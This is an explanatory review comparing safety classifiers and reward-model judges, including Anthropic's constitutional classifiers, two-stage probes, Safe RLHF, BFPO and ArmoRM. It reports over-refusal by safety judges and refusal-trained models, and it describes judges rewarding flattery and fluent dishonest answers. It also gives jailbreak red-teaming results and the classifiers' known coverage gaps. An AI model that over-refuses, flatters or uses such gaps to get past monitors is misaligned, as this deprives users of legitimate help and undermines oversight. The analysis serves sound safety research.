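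The researchers also left out the permitted rules one group at a time. The groups were harmless chemistry, harmless content on other subjects, and harmful content unrelated to chemical weapons. Leaving out any group made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

The last group includes phishing scams, Ponzi schemes and insider trading. The training data labels all of them harmless, which only means that another safeguard has to handle them. The permitted list also includes writing a product pitch and creating a business model canvas, so a flattering reply about a business plan would almost certainly pass. The developers created this coverage gap on purpose, whereas a similar gap in Dai and colleagues' cost model was an accident of the harm categories.

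Classifiers built from a model trained only to predict text did better than those built from a finished chat model, probably because a chat model has already learned a broader idea of harm that conflicts with the narrow labels. Touvron and colleagues had built Llama 2's judges from chat models.

### The case for a narrow judge

Anthropic first used the classifiers to protect a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It said at the time that the new protections targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were not meant to address unrelated problems or to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

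Everything else, from flattery to phishing scams, depends on the model's own training and on other safeguards.

One argument for the narrow scope is that false alarms add up. If a developer covered 20 subjects with separate classifiers, and each added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, refusals could rise by as much as 7.6 points. The increase would be smaller if the classifiers flagged some of the same conversations, but a developer who wanted to keep refusals rare would still have to raise the thresholds and miss more harm in each subject.

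Another argument is specific to weapons. Anthropic's experts advised that AI would mostly add to the danger by helping repeatedly with long processes that often fail. Small losses at each step then multiply. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which someone has a 95% chance of completing a step with a full answer from an AI system and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise. The chance of completing each step is then

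$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over ten steps, the chance of success falls from about 60% without the classifiers to about 7% with them. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake by asking again, so the real reduction could be much smaller.

Flattery is different because a single flattering reply can persuade someone to invest $30,000, so a judge that stops 60% of such replies prevents about 60% of the harm. A narrow judge can be worth using for weapons without being a good model for other problems.

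A narrow scope also makes a classifier's rules easier to write and test. Developers can list what is allowed and what is blocked, and change the list without retraining the policy. Dual-use requests are still difficult, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker might ask the same question. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of the blocking, which adds information about the user that the conversation's text can't provide. It also runs slower monitors on past conversations, which can be more accurate than the live classifiers but find a harmful reply only after the user has received it.

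### One judge for both sides of a conversation

The first system used one judge for the user's input and another for the model's output. On a sample of the human testers' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the trained model alone, 2% succeeded after Sharma and colleagues added the input judge, and 0.5% succeeded with both judges.

However, some harm is visible only to a judge that reads both the prompt and the reply. This is the split-evidence type of coverage gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two judges with an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then keeps judging the prompt and reply together as the policy writes the reply.

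The researchers counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table also includes two later versions of the system.

| System | Serious failures | Attackers' queries | Real traffic refused | Computation for the classifiers, compared with separate judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output judges | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
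| One judge that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The single judge had less than half as many serious failures per query as the separate judges and refused less real traffic, but it cost about 50% more to run.

With counts this small, the 15 failures would divide at least this favourably for the single judge about 25% of the time even if both systems were equally robust and each query were an independent attempt. The three systems that read both sides had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good only about 4.5% of the time. But the later systems used newer classifiers, and the researchers had changed the questions and the rewards for testers, so the combined result could partly reflect those changes.

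The two setups differ in more than what the judges read. The separate judges protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the single judge protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. A bigger concern is that the separate output judge was a smaller model than the single judge. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust, so some of the improvement may come from the single judge's size. A fair test would use separate judges of the same size as the single judge.

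Still, the researchers used the same kind of classifier that had screened inputs and gave it the replies as well, without any special training. If adding the replies did cause the improvement, it did so without new labels.

Research outside Anthropic supports part of this. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models and labelled the answers. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. A judge that reads only the prompt can't predict which model will give a harmful answer.

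The study also compared five trained classifiers with and without access to the answer. For four of them, the share of flagged exchanges that were actually harmful rose from 46–49% with the prompt alone to 58–64% with the answer as well. For the fifth, it rose from 7% to 75%. All five had been trained on prompts and answers together, so a classifier trained only on prompts might have done better than these did at judging prompts alone. The study didn't test judges that read only the answer, so it doesn't show how much an output judge gains from also reading the prompt.

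### A cheap screen and a careful second look

The single judge's main drawback was the compute it required. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by using two stages. A small classifier screens every conversation, and a larger one examines those it flags. A false alarm in the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the small classifier can flag far more conversations than if it blocked them itself. In this version, about 10% of conversations reached the second stage.

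The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing. This costs almost nothing. When the probe sends a conversation to the second stage, the system combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

This is another combination rule, but it doesn't require comparing helpfulness with safety, because both scores estimate the same kind of harm. The combination also performed better than either judge alone. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the classifier could each compensate for some of the other's mistakes.

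Training a probe to judge unfinished replies raises a problem with labels. The label covers a whole conversation, but a harmful reply may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly giving that beginning a low score. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position *t* by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is the probe's score at that position, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. Suppose a harmful reply gets scores of −3, −3 and 2. The last position receives about 99% of the weight, so the low scores at the start add almost no penalty. In a harmless reply, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, which suits a system where one alarm can end the reply.

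For a month from December 2025, the researchers ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, where its verdicts didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, which would mean 500 refusals per million exchanges.

Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of about 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The separate judges in the newer comparison are a better baseline, and their refusal rate was only 0.073%. The single judge's rate was 0.038%, lower than the final system's. The clearer gain is in computation, since Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

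In about 1,700 hours of testing, no participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system, though one may still exist. Bounty participants had also failed to find one that extracted fully detailed answers from the earlier two-stage version, but experts working outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Writing rules for both sides of each boundary

A broader classifier needs many more boundaries. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly available pair of small classifiers inspired by Anthropic's, with 29 harmful policies, 17 harmless ones and 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated matching harmless prompts with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a prompt about how to forge an invoice to cheat a client might be paired with one about how an accountant can spot a forged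 invoice. Both mention forged invoices, so the classifier can't use those words to tell them apart.

This addresses the weakness that Pandit and colleagues suspected in Safe RLHF's cost model and goes further than a general list of permitted subjects. Across seven public tests, the smaller classifier wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed an average of 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses came from incorrect labels in the tests.

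At the same false alarm rate, a million harmless prompts would produce 43,000 false alarms, compared with about 500 flags from Anthropic's narrow system. The rate should be lower in ordinary use, because publicly available safety tests contain many deliberately difficult prompts. Even so, the gap suggests that it is hard to cover many harms while blocking automatically.

HaloGuard 1.0 also reads only the user's prompt, so it can't detect flattery in the reply to a harmless request for feedback on a business plan. Adding a subcategory for flattery wouldn't change that. The classifier can't help with the question about burglars and front-door locks either, unless the user's wording reveals the purpose. A judge that read the answer could at least distinguish a safe overview from burglary instructions.

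### Releases that wait for better classifiers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining a later model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributes that delay mainly to work on alignment and on protecting the model from theft.

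A classifier that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one, even at the same error rate, because each harmful answer that gets through is more useful to an attacker. The figures from January 2026 therefore don't show whether the classifiers are reliable enough for later models.

Misuse classifiers also don't cover harm that a model causes while carrying out a legitimate task. Amodei writes that Anthropic separately limited its employees' access to a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

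## One judge or two: the direct comparisons

Replacing one judge with two usually changes several things at once. Annotators answer different questions, each judge learns from different pairs, and the developer needs a combination rule. Few published comparisons change only one of these, so a win for two judges may really be a win for better labels or a better training method. (Anthropic's classifier that reads both sides of a conversation replaced two judges with one, but both of them looked for the same kind of harm, so that result doesn't show whether helpfulness and safety can share a judge.)

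### Annotators agree more on two questions than on one

The best evidence for splitting the labels comes from Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers from the first round of training and give a single overall preference instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on the overall preference 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved fewer than 80% of the overall preferences but at least 90% of the separate labels.

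These gaps are larger than they look, because two people who guess will agree half the time. Suppose every pair has a right label, and each crowdworker independently finds it with probability *p*. Two crowdworkers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 69.00% then implies a *p* of about 0.81, and agreement of 61.65% implies about 0.74. Under this simple model, asking for an overall preference raises the share of wrong labels from about 19% to about 26%.

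But an overall preference may have no right label. For the question about burglars and front-door locks, every annotator might consider the complete answer more helpful and the refusal safer. If 60% of them cared more about helpfulness in this case, two annotators would agree on an overall preference only 52% of the time, even though nobody had made a mistake. Separate labels keep this disagreement out of the data, but the developer then settles it by choosing a weight or a limit, which replaces the annotators' range of opinions with the developer's judgment.

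Dai and colleagues also trained a policy on the overall preferences, using ordinary RLHF. In GPT-4's ratings, it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. This is evidence for Safe RLHF as a whole, but it doesn't establish how much the second judge contributed, because the ordinary RLHF policy was also trained without the safe-or-unsafe labels and the limit on average cost.

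### Separate labels without separate judges

A developer can keep both kinds of label and train no judges at all. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Their data record which answer in each pair is more helpful and whether each answer is safe. A formula turns these labels into one target:

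$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}\,S_{\text{more}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_{\text{less}} - \alpha$$

*S*<sub>more</sub> is 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if it isn't, and *S*<sub>less</sub> is the same for the less helpful answer. With α at 0.5, the value in their main experiments, the four possible cases are:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
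| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

A positive target raises the probability of the more helpful answer relative to the other, and a negative target lowers it. The target replaces the reward difference in the earlier formula for the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty. When both answers are unsafe, training favours the less helpful one, because clear instructions for doing harm are worse than vague ones.

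Zhang and colleagues compared this method, BFPO, with simpler ways of using similar data. They started from Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmless answers when prompted for harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness data | 10.99 | 62.94% |
| DPO on safety data | 4.34 | 96.91% |
| DPO on both | 14.71 | 39.71% |
| IPO on both | 13.15 | 89.76% |
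| BFPO on both | 13.33 | 95.24% |

Training with DPO on a mixture of the two datasets produced the most harmful policy, worse even than training on helpfulness data alone. IPO, a variant of DPO, did far better on the same naive mixture, so the DPO result doesn't show that helpfulness and safety data shouldn't share an objective. Like BFPO, IPO penalises the squared distance from a target. Most of BFPO's improvement over DPO therefore seems to come from the form of the loss, and a smaller part from combining the labels.

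BFPO also draws equal numbers of helpfulness and safety examples for each training batch. Without this balancing and with α at 0, its helpfulness score was 15.59 and 88.76% of its answers were harmless. It scored about 2.4 points higher than IPO on helpfulness, at nearly the same level of safety. So combining the labels helped, but by much less than the comparison with DPO suggests.

The developer still needs a rule for combining the two scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward that adds one constant to the helpfulness score and another to the safety score, then multiplies the results. OpenAI's safe-completions method similarly multiplies two scores.

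The coverage gap also remains. Zhang and colleagues treated every answer in their helpfulness dataset as safe because people had already filtered it. If that dataset contained a flattering reply to a business plan, the reply would count as safe even if nobody had checked it for flattery.

### How far ahead Llama 2's specialists were

Meta tested each of Llama 2's judges on the other's subject and on Anthropic's published pairs. The table shows how often each judge preferred the same answer as the annotators.

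| Test pairs | Safety judge | Helpfulness judge |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 55.4% | 72.0% |

Each judge was better at its own subject, but the safety judge led by 1.7 points on Meta's safety pairs, while the helpfulness judge led by 7 points on the helpfulness pairs. Meta held out 1,000 test pairs from every batch of annotations. With ten batches, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, so the safety judge's lead is probably real but small.

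The safety judge's lead is larger on the pairs that matter most. Where annotators had called one answer significantly better on the safety task, the safety judge chose wrongly 5.7% of the time and the helpfulness judge 10.1%. On pairs with a negligible difference, the safety judge was right 55.3% of the time and the helpfulness judge 54.5%, so including these pairs narrows the gap between their averages.

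The training data probably explains why one lead was so much smaller than the other, since the safety judge had seen relatively little helpfulness data. Meta suggested that the specialists did better because the tension between the two goals may confuse a single judge. That's plausible, but the test didn't include a joint judge trained on all the data, so it only compared judges trained on two unequal mixtures.

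### Fifty-four small judges

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* does include joint judges in its comparison. Tanwar and Atanasova trained each of six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family of 2019 and three from the newer SmolLM2 family, separately on helpfulness pairs, on harmlessness pairs, and on both. They ran each training setup with three random seeds, which produced 54 judges. All the training pairs came from the data Bai and colleagues had collected.

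They then used public benchmarks with 17 sets of helpfulness comparisons and eight of harmlessness comparisons. These are the approximate averages over the six base models:

| Training data | Helpfulness tests | Harmlessness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 51% | 31% |
| Harmlessness only | 44% | 71% |
| Both | 50% | 61% |

Some of the tests offer more than two answers, so guessing would score below 50%. The joint judges scored about one point lower than the helpfulness specialists and ten points lower than the harmlessness specialists, which looks like a good argument for using two judges.

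However, the harmlessness average favours any judge that likes refusals. Five of the eight tests contain only requests that a model should refuse, and two contain only requests that it should answer. The two parts of XSTest, the public test with many harmless requests that sound alarming, show what the specialists had learned:

| Training data | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when the model should answer | Average of the two |
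|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 51.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 52.2% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% | 75.0% |

A judge that always preferred the refusal would score 100% on requests that deserve one and 0% on those that don't, averaging 50%. The harmlessness specialists did barely better than that. They had learned to prefer refusals but had hardly learned to recognise which requests deserve one. The joint judges were far better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

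This doesn't settle the matter, because developers who train two specialized judges combine their scores. Suppose a safety judge scores refusing a dangerous request 3 points higher than answering it, while a helpfulness judge scores answering 1 point higher. On a harmless request with an alarming word, the safety judge scores refusing only 0.5 points higher, and the helpfulness judge again scores answering 1 point higher. Each judge is wrong about one request, but their summed scores are right about both, favoring refusal of the dangerous request by 2 points and an answer to the harmless one by 0.5. Tanwar and Atanasova compared a joint judge with each specialized judge separately and didn't test combined scores, so a two-judge system might do better or worse than the joint judge.

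They also measured how much of the specialists' ability the joint judges kept. If *J*, *H* and *S* are the sets of test items that the joint judge, the helpfulness specialist and the harmlessness specialist get right, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|J \cap (H \cup S)|}{|H \cup S|}$$

Average retention was 0.567 on the helpfulness tests and 0.623 on the harmlessness tests. Retention was highest for simple preferences, reaching 0.958 on one set of ordinary instructions. It was lowest where the worse answer looks deceptively good, falling to 0.238 on one such set.

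These figures look worse than they are, because an item counts for the specialists if either of them gets it right. There are only two possible answers, so when the specialists disagree, one of them must be right. If they always disagreed, they would be credited with every item, and retention would equal the joint judge's accuracy. The results come close to that. On the XSTest requests that deserve an answer, the joint judges had 63.9% accuracy and 0.677 retention. On a set of dangerous requests, they had 41.6% accuracy and 0.426 retention. No real system could match the specialists' combined record without knowing which specialist was right when they disagreed.

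### Larger judges and the mix of data

The specialists' failures on XSTest resemble those of the one-sided judges that Bai and colleagues trained in 2022. They also found that a joint judge could learn both qualities. Their judges ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better on both qualities at once and depended much less on the proportion of helpfulness pairs to harmlessness pairs. Adding a third task, judging summaries, didn't reduce accuracy on any of the tasks.

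Tanwar and Atanasova's results show a similar effect of size in one of their two model families. The table gives each SmolLM2 judge's accuracy on held-out pairs of the kind it was trained on.

| Size of base model | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Joint judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| 360 million parameters | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
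| 1.7 billion parameters | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

The joint judge's disadvantage shrinks from about six points to about one. The GPT-2 judges show no such trend. The largest joint judge in that family is roughly as far behind as the smallest, though its accuracy also varies most between seeds.

On the public harmlessness tests, the largest SmolLM2 joint judge averaged 72.1% and the specialist 72.5%, but their accuracy differed widely by type of request. The joint judge was correct on 68% of the XSTest requests that deserve an answer, compared with 4% for the specialist. On the set of dangerous requests, the joint judge was correct on 69% and the specialist on almost 100%, so a developer worried about such requests could reasonably want the specialist's score as well.

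The data mix may explain why the smaller joint judges lost so much on harmlessness and so little on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues' dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so a judge trained on all of it sees nearly three helpfulness pairs for each harmlessness pair. Bai and colleagues found that small judges are sensitive to the mix, so these judges should favour helpfulness. Training small joint judges on equal numbers of pairs would show how much of the loss on harmlessness is due to the mix.

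Both studies found that joint judges give less decisive scores. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness judges predicted people's choices with about the right confidence, while their joint judges were slightly underconfident. Tanwar and Atanasova found that even when a joint judge ranked two answers correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a specialist's. If all the score gaps shrink by the same factor, the developer can restore them by multiplying the scores. But if the gaps shrink more for dangerous requests, multiplying every score by the same amount would still leave the gaps too small for those requests.

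A developer who uses a joint judge still has to balance the two qualities. When Bai and colleagues' early policies recommended therapy too often, the team partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in the policy's training. With two judges, they could have lowered the weight on safety. Both changes shift the balance, but a weight is easier to adjust and explain.

Some of Bai and colleagues' problems came from what they asked annotators to do, and changing the number of judges could not have fixed them. On the harmlessness task, crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. The data therefore contained plenty of bad behaviour but little guidance on handling a harmful request well, for instance by explaining the danger or talking the user out of it. Bai and colleagues planned to ask for the best reply in future.

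Their joint judges also had a gap in honesty. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, their judge chose the better answer 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. Its three most confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. The judge strongly preferred a fluent reply with errors, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538), to one that admitted to not knowing.

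### Do the two goals compete inside the judge?

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked inside the networks for the cause of the joint judges' problems. They identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data. About 50% of the neurons in either the helpfulness specialist's set or the harmlessness specialist's set were in both, compared with about 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

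They then switched off groups of neurons in the joint judges:

| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Only in the harmlessness set | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Only in the helpfulness set | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

The shared neurons clearly matter most, even after accounting for how many there are. With an overlap of 50% and sets of equal size, the shared group is about twice as large as either unshared group, but switching it off did several times as much damage.

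To test whether the two goals conflict in these neurons, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the joint judge. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. If every copy had some effect, an average of −0.50 would mean opposite changes three quarters of the time. Helpfulness tests showed little sign of a conflict, with an average of −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons.

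The researchers conclude that the two goals compete for the same neurons, and that this is a key reason joint judges do worse. The first claim is better supported than the second. Most of the harmlessness tests are about whether to refuse a request, and the two specialists nearly always give opposite verdicts. Activity copied from one would therefore push the joint judge toward refusing, and activity from the other toward answering. But a good judge might also show these opposite pushes, because it needs some internal quantity that can move either way depending on the request. A better test would be whether the conflict is weaker in the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 judges, where joint training reduced accuracy only slightly.

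### Large general models as judges

A developer can also ask a large chat model to compare answers without training it as a judge. When Meta tried this in 2023, GPT-4 matched the annotators on 58.6% of Meta's helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs, about five and six points behind the relevant specialists. But the prompt only asked GPT-4 to choose the best answer, without defining "best" or including the guidelines that the annotators had followed.

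*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 judges on more than 18,000 pairs of answers, covering 37 kinds of helpfulness task and 12 kinds of harm. Some of the judges were trained reward models, and others were chat models prompted to judge. In a harder version of the test, a judge passed an item only if it ranked the best answer above every other answer in a list. The table ranks five of the judges by their average score across the two versions.

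| Judge | Type | Helpfulness rank | Harmlessness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat model | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat model | 1 | 7 (tied) |
| Starling-RM-34B | Reward model | 11 | 2 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | Reward model | 2 | 10 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 7 | 14 |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that it's hard for one judge to be competitive on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the top ten judges, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.57, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

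That figure probably overstates the trade-off, because selecting only the top ten creates some negative correlation by itself. A judge with a mediocre harmlessness score makes the list only if its helpfulness score is high, and vice versa. Ranking all 19 judges by their average scores gives a correlation of about +0.67. Judges that were good at one quality were usually good at the other, though the same judge was seldom the best at both.

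GPT-4o was nearly an exception. It ranked first on harmlessness, but this may overstate how well it judges, because another version of GPT-4 had scored the answers in the benchmark. Human annotators agreed with the labels from those scores on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs they checked. Some chat models also lost points on harmlessness because their safety training made them refuse to choose between answers to a harmful request.

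In the BFPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues approximated training with several rewards by taking both helpfulness and harmlessness scores from ArmoRM, a public model that ranks low on harmlessness. The resulting policy gave harmless answers only 64.88% of the time, and they suspected that ArmoRM's scores didn't separate good answers from bad ones well enough. BFPO's win over that baseline is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with using two good specialist judges.

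### Giving the judge the rules

Most of the trained judges in these comparisons learned a definition of harm from labels and can't easily be given another. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a safety judge that reads the developer's rules together with the conversation. It's a language model with 8 billion parameters, and its score depends on how likely it is to write "safe" or "unsafe" next:

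$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{rules, conversation})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{rules, conversation})}$$

To make the judge's scores depend on the rules, Jiang and colleagues kept real conversations and varied the rules around them, without needing people to label the new examples. In some examples, a language model adds a rule that the reply breaks, so a previously safe reply becomes unsafe. Others use a strict and a lenient version of the same rule. For instance, one version of a rule about violence might forbid a certain kind of gore that the other allows. The judge learns from these how strictness should affect the score.

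They compared this judge with others on two tests built around custom rules. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is the best possible.

| Judge | CoSApien, 200 prompts | DynaBench, 543 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a standard safety classifier | 0.840 | 0.131 |
| The chat model that the new judge started from | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| The new judge | 0.946 | 0.758 |

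The classifier, trained on a fixed list of harms, failed almost completely on DynaBench, whose rules often have little to do with ordinary ideas of safety. An ordinary chat model that could read the rules did nearly as well as the specially trained judge, so the ability to follow written instructions seems to have mattered more on DynaBench than training as a safety judge. Special training helped much more on CoSApien.

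The new judge doesn't follow its rules perfectly. It flagged 84.3% of conversations that broke a single rule when that rule was present. Deleting the rule lowered this only to about 72%, while replacing it with an explicit permission lowered it to about 14%. The judge evidently still applied much of what it had learned in training unless a rule explicitly permitted the content. This could help when a developer forgets to list a familiar harm, but it could also cause over-refusal when a developer deletes a rule on purpose.

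Zhou and colleagues found that more complex criteria for helpfulness tended to make chat models worse at judging which answer was better. They suggest that the criteria may have made the task harder, or that no universal standard of helpfulness exists.

Jiang and colleagues' judge scores only safety. To train policies, they multiplied its score by one from a separate helpfulness reward model, so their results support using judges that read rules but don't support using a single judge for everything. They trained policies for five settings, including a film production company and a language-learning service. With their main reinforcement learning method, policies trained with the new judge were safer and more helpful in all five settings than those trained with Llama Guard 3. They were also more helpful in all five than policies trained with the chat model the judge started from, but less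 safe. For language learning, the helpfulness score rose from 3.04 to 4.71, while the safety score fell from 0.93 to 0.83. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a developer weighs helpfulness against safety, though the chat model had probably made its policy refuse too much.

A judge like this would make a known coverage gap easier to close. A developer who discovered the flattery problem could add a rule that feedback on a business plan must mention serious risks, without first collecting thousands of new labels. The judge might not apply such a rule reliably, because flattery is unlike most of the harms in its training data, and nobody has tested this. The helpfulness reward model in those experiments took no rules as input, so it could still reward the flattery that the safety judge penalised.

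## Adding more judges and testing what they reward

A developer who finds that neither judge penalises flattery could train a third one to do it. That would probably reduce flattery, but it could make the remaining gaps worse. In Wang and Huang's model, a policy divides limited effort among several qualities and puts more into those that a judge scores. Suppose three qualities matter equally, a scored quality has twice the pull of an unscored one, and quality grows with the square root of effort:

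| Qualities with a judge | Effort on each scored quality | Effort on each unscored quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 17% |
| Two | 44% | 11% |
| Three | 33% | – |

The second judge improves one quality. If the qualities compete for effort, and only then, it also reduces the effort spent on the one that still has no judge.

### ArmoRM's nineteen scores

ArmoRM, the public reward model that ranked low on harmlessness in the RMB comparison, has far more than three scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gave a model with 8 billion parameters 19 outputs, known as heads. Each head predicts one kind of rating from an existing dataset:

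- Five predict human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
- Five predict GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction following and overall quality.
- Five concern computer code.
- Three predict general quality scores.
- One predicts whether an answer is safe.

A small network then reads the prompt and sets a weight for each head. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the reward is

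$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\left[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\right]$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* is the weight and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the head's score. The subtraction is there because most heads gave longer answers higher scores. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and for little when someone wants help with mathematics. Llama 2's switch does something similar but has only two settings.

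On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the ordinary reward model that Wang and colleagues built it from scored 83.6. A model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. The extra heads and weights helped ArmoRM, though some of the improvement may come from the additional training data.

Because the weights depend only on the prompt, flattery about the business plan ranks below another answer only if enough of the heads give it a low score. The safety head might not, because it was trained on about 30,000 answers from the BeaverTails dataset and had no labels for the 240,000 examples used to train the honesty head. The honesty head also had no labels for the BeaverTails answers, since each example had ratings only from its own dataset and training ignored missing ratings.

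### Why a head called "honesty" may not cover honesty

An independent study in 2026 tested whether ArmoRM's heads measure what their names suggest. The first step was to predict, from the model's internal state, whether an answer would score above or below the median on each head. The predictions were at least 73.8% accurate for all 19 heads. This success was almost guaranteed, because each head is a weighted sum of the numbers in that internal state.

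The heads did much worse at predicting human choices. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's published data, only the readability head reached the test's threshold of 65%. The honesty head agreed with people on 56.8% of pairs, the safety head on 52.0% and the helpfulness head on 42.9%.

These figures are less damning than they look. Anthropic's data mixes pairs chosen for helpfulness with pairs chosen for harmlessness, and a good helpfulness head should often be wrong about which answer is less harmful. On RewardBench, where many pairs test one particular ability, 17 of the 19 heads passed and the safety head reached 85.1%. The test also used HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities, to build pairs that differed a lot in one quality and little in the other four:

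| Head | Anthropic's mixed pairs | Pairs that differ mainly in this quality |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |

These five heads were trained on HelpSteer2's predecessor, so this was a fairly easy test. Even so, the helpfulness and correctness heads did far worse than the verbosity head. Correctness is harder to judge than length because it requires knowing the answer.

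The results for the other heads are harder to trust. They include results for heads called harmlessness, engagement, relevance and depth, none of which appear in Wang and colleagues' list, so some heads may be mislabeled. The readability head in that list was trained on ratings of code.

A correctly named head can still leave a gap. The honesty head predicts the honesty rating GPT-4 would give an answer, so if GPT-4 missed a false claim, the head learned to miss similar ones. Like other judges that read only the answer, it also misses dishonesty that appears only in the reasoning. Even a head that detected dishonesty perfectly would have almost no effect on the overall score if the prompt gave it a weight near zero.

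### Weighting rules by entropy

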